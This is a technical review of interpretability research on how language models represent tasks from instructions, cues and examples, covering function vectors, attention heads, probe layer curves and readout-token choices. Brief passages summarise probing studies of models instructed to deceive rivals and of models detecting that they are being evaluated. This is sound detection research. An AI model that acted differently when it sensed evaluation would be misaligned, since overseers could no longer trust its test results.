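Selecting the heads made a large difference. When Todd and colleagues instead added the average of GPT-J's whole residual stream at one layer, accuracy on the query alone rose only to 9.5%. The vector from the selected heads also worked in ordinary sentences. After "The word 'x', means", GPT-J gave an antonym 55.2% of the time with the antonym vector and 1.5% without it.

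Adding the vector in late layers had much less effect. This suggests that the vector triggers later layers to compute the answer rather than containing the answer itself, so it has to be added early enough for those layers to use it.

A probe may be able to identify the task at many positions where no vector can make the model perform it elsewhere. In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) gave Gemma 3 models demonstration prompts. Linear classifiers could identify the task throughout the prompt, but vectors that could make the model perform it elsewhere appeared only at certain tokens. For two counting tasks, even the best vectors recovered less than half of the accuracy the model reached with 32 examples, so a vector from one token does not always capture everything the model has inferred about the task.

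### The same task from an instruction and from examples

Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) extended the method to instructions in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* They used 50 tasks, such as naming a country's capital or giving a word's opposite. A larger model, Llama-3.1-405B, wrote the instructions after seeing examples of each task. Some were short ("Create an opposing term") and others ran to several sentences. An instruction has no answers to shuffle, so the researchers replaced it with text that does not describe the task: random tokens, passages from Wikipedia, or instructions for other tasks. They chose each replacement to match the original's length and its probability under the model.

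The vectors they extracted from instructions worked. In the best models, adding one to a query with no instruction raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50%. But when they listed the 20 heads with the largest effects for instructions and the 20 for demonstrations, the two lists had only 7 heads in common in the Llama-3.2-3B models and 4 in the Llama-3.1-8B models. The numbers were the same for the base and post-trained versions of each model. (Post-training is the stage that teaches a model to follow instructions.)

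The overlap is small but far above chance. The 3B models have 672 heads and the 8B models have 1,024, so two random lists of 20 would share fewer than one head on average. The heads on both lists tended to be in later layers. Their average outputs under instructions and demonstrations also became more similar with depth, which suggests that the two routes partly converge.

Post-training changed the depth of the instruction heads. In the base models, the heads identified using only instructions were on average several layers deeper than those identified using only demonstrations. In the post-trained versions, the two groups were at almost the same depth. The same instruction might therefore supply the task to the last token at an earlier layer in a chat model than in its base version. However, these depths are for the most influential heads, and a probe could detect traces of the instruction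 in much earlier layers.

Instructions also relied less on a few strong heads. Across the four Llama models, the top 20 heads for demonstrations had an average effect 2.2 to 4.8 times that of the top 20 for instructions. Davidson and colleagues conclude that models infer the task more diffusely from instructions. If so, the top 20 heads capture less of the instruction mechanism than of the demonstration mechanism, and comparing the two top-20 lists may understate how much the mechanisms overlap.

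Adding both vectors usually gave higher accuracy than adding either one alone, which could mean that they contain different information about the task. But adding the same vector twice did about as well in some models, so part of the gain came from a stronger push in the same direction.

### Swapping heads and activations

Building a function vector requires choosing attention heads and the prompts over which to average their outputs. Davidson and colleagues took the heads identified with instructions and averaged their outputs over demonstration prompts, then did the reverse. Both combinations gave lower accuracy than vectors that used instructions for both choices or demonstrations for both. In most comparisons, accuracy fell less with instruction heads and demonstration prompts than with demonstration heads and instruction prompts.

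To explain the asymmetry, they measured the causal effect of each group of heads in both settings. These are the averages for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, as changes in the probability of the correct answer:

| Heads identified with | Effect with demonstrations | Effect with instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 0.0147 | 0.0019 |
| Instructions | 0.0037 | 0.0067 |

The instruction heads had an effect of 0.0037 in the demonstration setting, about twice the 0.0019 effect of the demonstration heads in the instruction setting. Davidson and colleagues take this as evidence that instructions rely on heads that also play a minor part in learning from demonstrations, while the main demonstration heads are less useful for instructions.

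The comparison changes, though, when effects are measured relative to those of each setting's own top heads. In the demonstration setting, the instruction heads had 25% of the top heads' effect, while in the instruction setting the demonstration heads had 28%. The demonstration heads were further ahead on this measure in the other three Llama models, with 50% against 21% in the base 3B model, for instance. Much of the asymmetry could therefore arise because demonstrations produce larger effects in whichever heads carry the task. Davidson and colleagues reply that the median head has a larger effect with instructions than with demonstrations, but that head has almost no effect in either setting, so it is a poor guide to the few that matter.

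Base models appear able to use an instruction vector even though they are less able than post-trained models to build one. Adding instruction vectors from post-trained models to the corresponding base models raised accuracy substantially in three of them, nearly to the level of the post-trained versions given the same vectors. In the Llama-3.2 models, the effect was minimal or slightly negative.

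### Heads whose output names the task

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, found much more overlap between instructions and demonstrations when they selected heads by a different rule. They used the logit lens to turn each head's output into words and looked for words that describe the task. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example:

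| Prompt | Head | Words the head promotes |
|---|---|---|
| "The capital city of Japan is" | layer 16, head 25 | cities, towns |
| "England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:" | layer 16, head 25 | cities, towns |
| "The antonym of push is" | layer 13, head 22 | opposite, reverse |
| "narrow: wide; avoid: confront; revoke: grant; push:" | layer 13, head 22 | reverse, opposite |

The researchers call these lexical task heads. A head qualifies on a prompt if at least one of the ten tokens it promotes most is on a list of words describing the task. It qualifies for a prompting style if it does so on at least 10% of the prompts in that style. Using only prompts the model answered correctly, Yang and colleagues found that on average 73% of a task's lexical task heads qualified under both styles. They studied 17 tasks, most of which are also in Davidson and colleagues' set.

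The rule is fairly loose, since a head can count as shared even if its output names the task in only one in ten prompts of each style. Copying may also inflate the overlap. The prompt "The capital city of Japan is" contains "city", so a head could promote "cities" there without the model inferring the task. The demonstration prompt contains no such word, so the same output there is better evidence that the model inferred the task.

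Yang and colleagues provide stronger evidence from a causal intervention. They averaged the lexical heads' outputs over prompts of one style, multiplied the averages by a scaling factor, and inserted them into a prompt that contained only the query, such as "Japan:". Averages from instructions and from demonstrations raised accuracy by similar amounts, while averages from a related task, such as naming the country's currency, did not have the same effect. Depending on the task, the intervention recovered between 10% and 90% of the model's performance. For tasks near 10%, components other than the lexical heads must represent most of the task.

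### When the representation is weak

Models often answer a question correctly under one wording and incorrectly under another. Yang and colleagues found that prompts that led to correct answers activated more lexical task heads, and activated them more strongly. Adding examples to a prompt had a similar effect. In 14 of the 17 tasks, accuracy rose with the number or strength of active heads. These are correlations, so the researchers also replaced the heads' outputs in failed prompts with averages from successful ones. Scaling up those averages corrected some failures and strengthened the correct answer in retrieval heads, which the researchers define as heads whose output contains the answer.

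A prompt can also activate the wrong task. Yang and colleagues gave the model a prompt that paired Siri with Apple and the Hwasong-6 missile with North Korea, and ended with "Bluesmobile". The intended answer was the car's manufacturer, Dodge, but the model answered "America". Ambiguous examples like the missile activated fewer heads for naming a product's maker and strengthened those for naming its country.

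Differences in how strongly instructions activate heads could also affect layer curves. If two instructions for the same task activate the same heads, but one does so half as strongly, a probe's score may cross a fixed threshold several layers later for the weaker instruction.

### Do the two findings conflict?

Davidson and colleagues found that instructions and demonstrations shared 4 to 7 of their top 20 attention heads, while Yang and colleagues found 73% overlap. Both results can be correct, because they selected heads by different criteria. Davidson and colleagues ranked heads by how much they raised the probability of the correct answer, averaged over all tasks, and kept a fixed number. Yang and colleagues made a separate list for each task and kept every head that produced the task's name often enough.

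Yang and colleagues found little overlap between their lexical heads and the top 20 function-vector heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. So a model may carry information about the task to the last token in at least two ways, one that depends on how the prompt presents the task and another that mostly does not.

Other work also finds that the heads selected depend on the ranking criterion. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) ranked heads by causal effect and by how consistently they represent a concept across prompt formats, and the two rankings identified different heads. In Llama 3.1 70B, vectors from the causal heads clustered by format, while vectors from the consistent heads clustered by concept. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) ranked heads by how far their output on a task departs from their average output on general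 text. For one task, only two of its top ten heads were also in the causal top ten.

The disagreement may still be partly an artefact of the methods. Function-vector selection tests one head at a time, but the OLMo-2 results suggest that instruction representations work best in combination. A head that both styles use could miss the top 20 because it has little effect alone. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that their method could have missed a common representation. The lexical method can detect only information that translates into words, and its results depend on a hand-made list of which words count.

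The causal results suggest that instructions and demonstrations work in partly the same way. Lexical-head averages from one style can substitute for those from the other, which should not happen if the two worked entirely separately. But Davidson and colleagues found only 4 shared heads out of 20 in the 8B models, fewer than would be expected if the two worked in the same way throughout, even with an imperfect ranking.

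### What this implies for bare cues

Both studies compare instructions with demonstrations, and neither measures how a bare cue differs from a full instruction. Some of Yang and colleagues' instruction templates are close to bare cues, such as "Country?" and "Task: Synonym", while others are full sentences, such as "Which nation does the park belong to?" However, they pooled these templates when they calculated the 73% overlap, so that figure cannot show whether the two kinds rely on the same heads. Davidson and colleagues compared instructions of up to 16 tokens with longer ones and found little difference in the top heads. Length alone therefore seems to matter little, but even their short instructions describe the task.

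A cue that names its task, like "Antonym:", would probably activate lexical task heads, since a head could promote "opposite" or "antonym" after attending to that one word. If the same heads were active for "Give the word that means the reverse of this one", the two prompts might share a task representation, or the heads might be copying a related word from each prompt. A cue that does not name its task, such as the "Okay" that made Olmo check its reasoning, would be a better test, because copying could not explain why heads promoted words like "verify" after it.

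The XOR argument supports a prediction about layers based on how the label relates to the words, not on the length of the prompt. If a researcher used simple wording like "Brief:" for the cues and only negated wording like "do not be brief" and "do not be lengthy" for the instructions, the label would first become decodable at a later layer for the instructions, even if the model controlled answer length in the same layers for both.

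## Layer curves for the same inputs under different prompts

To measure how wording affects a layer curve, a researcher can keep the inputs and labels fixed, change only the prompt around them, and train new probes for each prompt. In the most extensive test of this kind, *A Unified View on Emotion Representation in Large Language Models*, Maheswaran and Desarkar (2026) used short texts, each labelled with one of six emotions, and five instruction-tuned models: Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, and Gemma 2 2B and 9B. At every layer, they trained a logistic regression to predict the label from the residual stream at the last token.

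They presented each text in four ways:

| Prompt | Wording |
|---|---|
| No instruction (P0 in the paper) | The text alone |
| Short instruction (P1) | "What is the emotion expressed in the following context?", then the text |
| Long instruction (P1-long) | A request for the text's primary emotion, advice to judge by its overall tone, then the text |
| Instruction with examples (P2) | A request for the emotion, two solved examples (a birth is "joy", a dog's death is "sadness"), the text, then "Answer:" |

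The long instruction and the prompt with examples have almost the same number of tokens (41 and 40 in Llama), which makes it possible to check whether length alone explains a difference. The prompt with examples also includes a full instruction.

The texts came from four sources. The first is a set of scenarios, generated by a language model, that address the reader as "you" and evoke an emotion without using emotion keywords. The second, Crowd-eVent, contains people's accounts of events, labelled with the emotion they reported. The researchers also used a version of it with the emotion words masked. The third is a dialogue set of everyday conversations, and the fourth is a set of Twitter posts labelled automatically from their hashtags.

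### How far an instruction delays the onset

On the dialogue data, the probes for Llama-3.1-8B reached 90% accuracy at layer 7 with no instruction and at layer 13 with the short one. (The numbering starts at 0, which appears to be the output of the first layer.) But the size of this delay depends heavily on the threshold. Here are the onset layers for five accuracy thresholds:

| Accuracy | No instruction | Short | Long | With examples |
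|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.80 | 5 | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.90 | 7 | 13 | 10 | 9 |
| 0.95 | 9 | 14 | 11 | 10 |
| 1.00 | 16 | 18 | 19 | 14 |

The short instruction does not delay the onset at a threshold of 0.70, but delays it by six layers at 0.90. It seems to slow the last part of the curve's rise more than the first part.

Some of the dialogue scores are suspiciously high. Llama-3.1-8B reached 100% under every prompt, and Gemma-2-9B was at 99% by layer 1 with no instruction, while the three smaller models never got above 75%. Maheswaran and Desarkar suggest that larger models are better at representing the different mental states of the speakers. That could explain a gap between larger and smaller models, but it's hard to see how it would produce perfect agreement with the annotators on 463 conversations within the first few layers. Some conversations may also occur in both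 the training and test sets, which would let a probe recognise them, but that wouldn't explain on its own why the smaller models did so much worse.

The generated scenarios are a safer basis for comparison, because all five models had similar final scores on them. These are the onset layers at 90% accuracy:

| Model | Layers | No instruction | Short | Long | With examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
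| Llama 1B | 16 | 4 | 9 | 3 | 8 |
| Llama 3B | 28 | 6 | 9 | 4 | 9 |
| Llama 8B | 32 | 4 | 12 | 4 | 9 |
| Gemma 2B | 26 | 7 | 9 | 7 | 10 |
| Gemma 9B | 42 | 7 | 9 | 7 | 9 |

The short instruction delayed the onset in every model, by two to eight layers. The two-layer delays in Gemma could easily be noise, because the test set has 250 texts and a difference of 0.02 in accuracy is only five texts.

On Crowd-eVent, the direction of the effect depends on the model and the threshold. In Gemma-2-9B, accuracy reached 0.60 at layer 4 with the short instruction and at layer 7 without it, so the instruction made the onset earlier. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two curves cross: probes did better without the instruction at layer 3 (0.65 against 0.60) but much worse by layer 15 (0.69 against 0.81). With a threshold of 0.50, the onset is at layer 2 without the instruction and layer 3 with it. With a threshold of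 0.70, the onset is at layer 16 without the instruction and layer 9 with it. If only one of these thresholds were reported, the instruction could appear to make emotion decodable either later or earlier, depending on the threshold.

### What an instruction adds in later layers

The largest effect of prompting was on the Twitter data, where it changed how high the curve went. Always guessing "joy" would be right 35% of the time. The highest accuracy at any layer was:

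| Model | No instruction | Short | Long | With examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3B | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| Llama 8B | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Gemma 2B | 0.58 | 0.83 | not reported | 0.77 |
| Gemma 9B | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.75 |

Maheswaran and Desarkar attribute this to what the model has to predict next. If the prompt asks for an emotion, the later layers maintain and strengthen the emotion representation, because the next token depends on it. If it doesn't ask for one, those layers may replace the representation with something more useful for continuing the text.

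Llama 1B on Crowd-eVent fits this account well. Without an instruction, accuracy peaked at 0.71 around layers 6 to 8, fell to 0.64 at layer 12 and recovered to 0.69 at the end. With the short instruction, it rose from 0.64 at layer 6 to 0.79 at the end. On the Twitter data, however, preserving an early signal can't fully explain the difference. In Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy at layer 3 was 0.57 both with and without the short instruction. It then gradually fell to 0.51 without the instruction, but rose to 0.81 with it. Most of that rise comes from information that the probe couldn't decode from any earlier layer, so the later layers must have added it or put it in a form that the probe could use.

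A probe can also score below 0.6 when more of the information is present. When Maheswaran and Desarkar trained probes on the output of Llama-3.1-8B's attention layers instead, accuracy without an instruction reached 0.64 at layer 3 and 0.68 at layer 25. The model adds each attention output to the residual stream, yet probe accuracy there still peaked at 0.57. The emotion signal may have been small compared with the rest of the stream, which would make it harder for a regularised probe (one that training penalises for large weights) to find.

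They also looked for individual neurons that respond to particular emotions. With the short instruction, 10 to 20 neurons per layer were common to all the datasets, compared with fewer than 10 without it. They suspect the additional shared neurons respond to the instruction and have little to do with emotion. A probe could also be relying partly on signals that come from the instruction and have little to do with emotion.

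### Why the long instruction resembled no instruction

The long instruction asks for the emotion more explicitly than the short one, yet its curves look like those for the text alone. On the Twitter data, its peak was 0.57 to 0.59, at most two points above the peak with no instruction. On the generated scenarios, its onset was the same or slightly earlier. Maheswaran and Desarkar included it as a control for length and conclude that extra tokens can't explain the advantage of the prompt with examples, which seems right. But if asking for an emotion causes the late rise, the long instruction should have caused one too.

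The last token may explain this. In the long prompt, the text comes last, so the probe is reading the final word or punctuation mark of the text, just as it does with no instruction. The prompt with examples ends with "Answer:", where the model is about to name an emotion. As printed in the paper, the short prompt also ends with the text. Its results, though, resemble those for the prompt that ends with "Answer:", even at the first layer. These are the first-layer accuracies for Gemma-2-9B:

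| Data | No instruction | Long | Short | With examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| Crowd-eVent | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.49 |

The short prompt used in the experiment may also have ended with a fixed "Answer:" that the printed version leaves out. This is a guess, but it would explain most of the pattern. It would also change what the main comparison means. With the short instruction, the onset could be later because attention has to collect information about the text at a new token, and late accuracy could be higher because the model is about to produce the label there.

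A control experiment on truth supports this explanation. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes to separate true from false statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." They trained one set of probes on the statements alone and another with "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it. The two sets of probe weights mostly pointed in very different directions. When they removed "Answer:" but kept the question, the directions became highly aligned with those for the statements alone. Replacing the colon after "Answer" with a full stop made almost no difference. So an instruction placed before a text may change little at the text's last token, and a good part of the apparent effect of instructions may come from adding a cue such as "Answer:" after the text.

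### Naming an emotion or asking for one

Maheswaran and Desarkar also ran a test that comes closer to comparing a cue with an instruction. One prompt (P3) named the emotion, as in "Consider the anger of the following scenario", and another (P4) asked what the inferred emotion was. Both ended with "Answer:", so this comparison avoids the last-token problem.

Here they used reading vectors instead of trained classifiers. For anger, the method works as follows:

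1. Pair each scenario that expresses anger with one that expresses another emotion, and put both in the same prompt.
2. Subtract the last-token vector of the second from that of the first.
3. Find the direction along which these differences vary most (their first principal component). This is the reading vector, up to its sign.
4. Choose the sign that usually gives the angry scenario the higher score.
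5. On new pairs, count how often the angry scenario scores higher. Chance is 50%.

Accuracy in Llama-3.1-8B rose progressively through the layers when the emotion was named in the prompt. With the open question, accuracy rose in the early layers, dipped, recovered quickly, and ended higher than when the emotion was named.

The word "anger" cannot separate a pair by itself, since it is in both prompts. Suppose that the instruction added the same vector c to every scenario's representation s. Then

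(s₊ + c) − (s₋ + c) = s₊ − s₋

and c would cancel. Both prompts would give the same reading vectors and the same curve. Since the curves differed, the instruction must have changed how the model represented the scenarios themselves. This is more than a record of the wording, although it doesn't show that either prompt made the model identify the emotion at an earlier layer.

The dip is harder to interpret because the first principal component is the direction of greatest variation, which may not be the direction that best separates anger from other emotions. In some early layers, this component may reflect an unrelated difference between the scenarios, and a trained probe at the same layer might show no dip. A third prompt (P5) asked for the emotion but presented the scenario as a line of dialogue by "Speaker A" or "Speaker B". Its early-layer results also differed, so some of the gap between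 naming an emotion and asking for one could come from incidental wording.

Reading vectors from different datasets had low similarity in early layers, and in Gemma-2-9B some pointed in opposite directions. In later layers, the vectors became much more consistent across datasets. Using the open question throughout, the researchers tested vectors from the generated scenarios on the other texts. For sadness in Crowd-eVent, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy was 93.5% with these vectors and 96.5% with vectors from Crowd-eVent itself. For surprise in the dialogue data, the vectors from the generated scenarios did better than the dataset's own (77% against 70.5%).

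### Two earlier findings about where emotion is

Maheswaran and Desarkar wanted to explain why two earlier papers disagreed about which layers represent emotion. *LLaMAs Have Feelings Too*, by Di Palma, De Bellis and colleagues, probed Llama models without an instruction and, by their account, found emotion in the early layers. The other paper gave the model an instruction with examples and found emotion in the middle layers. Maheswaran and Desarkar attribute the difference mainly to the prompts. They argue that asking for an emotion keeps it represented in later layers, so scores peak later.

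The two papers also used different texts, Twitter posts in the first and Crowd-eVent in the second. Because the new study crossed both datasets with both prompts, its curves can show how much each factor matters. This is the first layer at which Llama-3.1-8B's probes reached their highest accuracy, with that accuracy in brackets:

| Data | No instruction | With examples |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 3 (0.57) | 24 (0.78) |
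| Crowd-eVent | 16 (0.73) | 13 (0.82) |

The two original combinations are Twitter with no instruction (layer 3) and Crowd-eVent with examples (layer 13), so the study reproduces the disagreement. On Twitter, changing the prompt moves the peak 21 layers later, as the explanation predicts, but on Crowd-eVent it moves the peak slightly earlier. Without an instruction, switching from Twitter to Crowd-eVent moves the peak from layer 3 to layer 16. Some of these curves are so flat that their exact peaks mean little (Crowd-eVent without an instruction was already at 0.71 by layer 9). Even so, the prompt alone doesn't explain the disagreement, because the dataset matters about as much and the effect of each depends on the other.

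The papers may also have used different methods to read the layers. Di Palma and colleagues compared several ways of pooling all the tokens and found that combining their minimum, mean and maximum worked well, whereas the last token worked best in the other paper. Reports of the related finding for sentiment (positive or negative tone) are also inconsistent. Maheswaran and Desarkar cite the Llama paper for sentiment in the later layers, but Di Palma and colleagues say in their poster that it was most concentrated in the middle ones.

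### True and false statements

Poulis and colleagues tested how well truth could be decoded from Llama and Gemma models given factual and arithmetic statements, with no instruction and with several questions about correctness. In Llama-3.1-8B, the instructions sometimes made truth decodable only from a later layer, and sometimes lowered the peak of the layer curve. The delay was largest for statements like "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille."

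This result doesn't quite fit the idea that later layers strengthen whatever the prompt asks for. The prompt "Is the following correct?" requires the model to output whether a statement is correct, but the AUROC for arithmetic with three operations was only 0.59. Perhaps the model couldn't do the arithmetic, in which case no prompt would have helped. Identifying emotion in a short text is probably much easier for an 8-billion-parameter model.

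The same study gives a reason to be cautious about an early onset without an instruction. Probes trained on simple statements about cities were almost perfect from layer 4. But when Poulis and colleagues applied them to negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the AUROC was near 0 in layers 4 to 10, and the probes ranked these statements correctly only from the middle layers on. In the early layers, the probes may have been detecting that Paris and France go together, which makes an ordinary statement true and a negated one false. If an instruction had delayed the layer-4 onset, it might have delayed only access to that association, without changing the layer at which the model worked out whether the statement was true.

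### Minimal prompts and irrelevant prompts

In *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026) compared ten minimal prompts with ten instruction prompts for each dataset. The minimal prompts gave little or no description of the task, while the instruction prompts said what to do and listed the possible labels. The researchers tested base and instruction-tuned versions of five models on sentiment, news topics, emotions and four sets of multiple-choice questions. For each prompt and layer, they trained a classifier on the layer's output, then averaged the accuracies over the ten prompts of each type.

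From the middle layers onwards, the classifiers did well with both kinds of prompt. The two kinds gave similar results on the sentiment and news datasets. On a harder dataset with seven emotions, instruction prompts gave higher accuracy that varied less from prompt to prompt. On multiple-choice questions, minimal prompts did about 10% worse on average, and their results varied much more.

The effect on the models' outputs was larger. With minimal prompts, Llama-3.1-8B often gave the label words probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³¹. On multiple-choice questions, output accuracy varied by 20 to 30% across minimal prompts and by 2 to 3% across instruction prompts. So a minimal prompt can leave a label fairly easy to decode while making the model very unlikely to state it. A full instruction may hardly matter for finding where a model represents sentiment, but it matters much more for predicting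 what the model will write.

Unlike the minimal prompts, the instruction prompts in the sentiment, news and emotion tests describe the task and list the labels, so the results can't separate the effects of these two changes. The multiple-choice tests are different because the questions already list their options. Pecher and colleagues call the method linear probing, but their classifier was a support vector machine with a radial basis function kernel, which can draw curved boundaries. Such a classifier can solve the XOR problem posed by "do not be brief" by itself if the relevant words are readable, so its early-layer scores are weaker evidence of what the model has already computed.

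An earlier study, *Do Prompts Reshape Representations?* (Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Hovy, 2025), found no consistent benefit from relevant prompts. The researchers had expected sentiment to be easier to decode with a question about sentiment than with a question about toxicity or a string of random words. They tested three older and smaller models, BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on 26 templates, including the unmodified text and five random ones such as "Spiky hospital aspiring tooth scale?". The tasks were toxicity, sentiment, topic, and whether one sentence follows from another.

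The effect of prompts depended on the model and the dataset. For toxicity and film-review sentiment, almost any prompt, even a random one, improved BERT's probe scores, while prompts consistently lowered GPT-2's. For topics, even relevant prompts did not significantly improve BERT's scores. The researchers also measured how well natural clusters of the vectors matched the labels. On the film reviews, using BERT's second-to-last layer, the score was 88.36 with no prompt, 88.66 with random words and 88.72 with questions about sentiment, so random words were enough to produce most of the small gain.

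The two studies agree more than their conclusions suggest. Both found that the prompt made little difference to how well a probe could decode topics in the AG News dataset. Pecher and colleagues found their large effects on harder tasks and in models up to a hundred times bigger. The method of reading the vectors also matters, because Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Hovy mostly averaged over all tokens, which dilutes any change the prompt makes at one position. Their toxicity, sentiment and topic templates also put the text last, like the long emotion instruction that had so little effect. Their main results come from the last one or two layers, so these results can't establish whether a relevant prompt changed the onset.

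### How much of this evidence is about bare cues

No published study appears to compare a one-token cue with a full instruction for the same behaviour, layer by layer. The prompt that names an emotion does so inside a sentence, so it isn't a one-token cue. The minimal classification prompts are closer to one, but the published layer curves average over ten of them, so they don't isolate the effect of a single word.

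Some of the most useful indirect evidence comes from Jayabahu's game in which a model should tell the truth to allies and lie to rivals. In one experiment he gave Llama-3.1-8B the same 400 trials under 15 wordings of the instruction to deceive. At the last token, he measured how far each wording moved the vector from its value under a reference wording, as a fraction of the vector's length. These are the averages:

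| Layer | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 24 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ally trials | 0.075 | 0.098 | 0.184 | 0.235 | 0.186 | 0.240 |
| Rival trials | 0.075 | 0.098 | 0.187 | 0.331 | 0.288 | 0.361 |

The prompt contains the whole instruction on both kinds of trial, but the instruction calls for a lie only on rival trials. Up to layer 12, changing the wording had practically the same effect on both kinds. From layer 16, it had a larger effect on rival trials for all 14 alternative wordings. This looks like two stages, in which the early layers reflect the difference in wording and the later ones also reflect what the wording implies for the trial at hand. But the size of the extra effect on rival trials didn't reliably track how much the wording changed the model's behaviour. The correlation was 0.73 across the 14 wordings, but fell to 0.19 when a single wording was removed.

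A second experiment, with Gemma-2-9B, comes closest to isolating a cue word. Jayabahu wrote five pairs of honest and deceptive instructions. In four pairs, contrasting cue words such as "truth" and "falsehood" or "correct" and "wrong" reveal which instruction is deceptive. The fifth has no such words and only specifies which value to report. He trained probes on four pairs to detect the deceptive instruction and tested them on the remaining one. At layer 8, the AUROC was at least 0.969 for every test pair with cue words and 0.404 for the pair without them. For that last pair, it was 0.501 at layer 16 and 0.991 at layer 24. Apparently, the early probes had learned the cue words, and only later layers had a signal common to all five wordings. Each cue word is part of a full instruction, so the experiment can't show what the curve would look like if the cue were the whole request.

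## Why the token that is read matters

In the prompt "Why is the sky blue? Brief", the last token is the cue "Brief", so a probe on that token can detect the cue at the embedding layer. In "Brief: Why is the sky blue?", the last token is a question mark, and information about the cue reaches it only through attention. The readout position (the token or tokens whose activations the researcher gives to the probe) is called "the last token" in both cases, but the probe samples a different stage of processing.

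Prompt families tend to differ in length, in their final token and in where the informative word stands. Suppose a researcher compares each of these prompts with plain questions that request nothing and end in a question mark:

| Request | Prompt | Last token | AUROC at the embedding layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue in front | "Brief: Why is the sky blue?" | ? | 0.5 |
| Cue at the end | "Why is the sky blue? Brief" | Brief | 1 |
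| Instruction in front | "Answer in one short sentence. Why is the sky blue?" | ? | 0.5 |
| Instruction at the end | "Why is the sky blue? Answer in one short sentence." | . | 1 |

In the last row, the full stop alone separates the two groups. Someone who put cues in front and instructions at the end would conclude that instructions become decodable earlier than cues, when the full stop actually caused the difference.

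### The usual choices

Most studies read the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts the first token of its answer. In a chat model, "last token" is ambiguous because the chat template adds fixed tokens after the user's message. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* found that the vector at the end of the user's instruction encoded whether the request was harmful, while the vector at the end of the whole prompt encoded whether the model would refuse. Removing the template tokens after the instruction also made models refuse much less often, so those tokens affect the model's behaviour as well as the probe's result.

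A probe that reads the last token of a true or false statement is often reading a full stop. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) criticises this choice of token. "Boston is in the US." becomes true at "US", so a probe on the full stop works only if the model carries that information one token further. The paper argues that nobody knows the relevant position in advance. It also found that existing probes made confident predictions at words like "the" and "of", before the sentence had stated anything.

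Another option is to read the answer tokens. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) trained probes to predict whether a response was wrong, using every layer and every token from the end of the question to the end of the response. The signal weakened as the model generated text, peaked at the tokens that state the answer, and rose again near the end, though less strongly. Within the answer, the last token gave better results than the first.

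A researcher who doesn't want to pick a token can combine several. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, one method scores each of T tokens and averages the scores. For a linear score, this is the same as scoring the average vector:

(1/T) Σ (w·h_i + b) = w·[(1/T) Σ h_i] + b

Another method in that paper, the attention probe, learns how much weight to give each token. This can raise its score, but it makes prompt families harder to compare, because the probe may weight the cue word most heavily in one family and the final token in another.

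No single rule for which tokens to read works best everywhere. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, found that the last token separated true from false answers, and positive from negative reviews, better than taking maxima over the tokens. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) computed vectors for steering a model between languages and found that averages worked better than the last token, which was sensitive to punctuation and position. *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026) compared five rules on two datasets. Averaging over the question or the last few tokens often matched the last token on one dataset and often did worse on the other. An average also hides where its information came from. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) points out that a gain from averaging could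 come from one region of the text or from combining several.

The choice of token can change the layers at which a distinction appears. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, tested whether a difference-in-means direction could tell benchmark prompts from ordinary conversations. In Nemotron-49B, the last-token AUROC was about 0.8 in the earliest layers and near chance in the rest. With an average over all the prompt's tokens, it was 0.55 to 0.6 in the early layers and about 0.3 in the middle and late ones, where the direction separated the groups but ranked them backwards. The distinction therefore appears confined to the first few layers when read at the last token, but clearest from the middle onwards when averaged over the prompt.

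### Input tokens and output tokens

Waldis, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructions shape Production of Language, not Processing*, compared two readout positions while changing the prompt. They used five tasks with yes-or-no answers:

- whether a sentence is grammatical (BLiMP)
- whether it contains a stereotype (StereoSet)
- whether its reasoning is coherent (oLMpics)
- whether a scenario is plausible given world knowledge (EWOK)
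- whether a claim about a short story, such as where someone left a banana, follows from it (ToM, for theory of mind)

Each item appeared in three arrangements: after an instruction, before an instruction, or after four solved examples with no instruction. The main models were Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-2-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B. At each layer, the researchers trained one linear probe on the average vector of the input tokens (the text to be judged) and another on the output tokens. They measured task information by how accurately each probe predicted the correct judgement.

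Across the three arrangements, probe accuracy varied by at most ±0.7 percentage points for input tokens and ±2.2 points for output tokens. Averaged over models and tasks, accuracy peaked around layer 15 for input tokens and layer 17 for output tokens. Reading output tokens instead of input tokens therefore moved the peak about two layers later, similar to the delay in onset that the short emotion instruction caused in the Gemma models.

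The models' accuracy ranged only from about 63% to 66%, but individual answers changed more. The two arrangements with an instruction agreed on 77% of items, and all three agreed on 48%.

To relate probe accuracy to behaviour, Waldis and colleagues used Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1. Across models, tasks and arrangements, τ between task information and the model's accuracy was −0.15 for input tokens and 0.62 for output tokens. The first figure partly reflects differences between tasks. When they compared individual items within each task, input tokens did track behaviour, though always less closely than output tokens:

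| Task | τ, input tokens | τ, output tokens |
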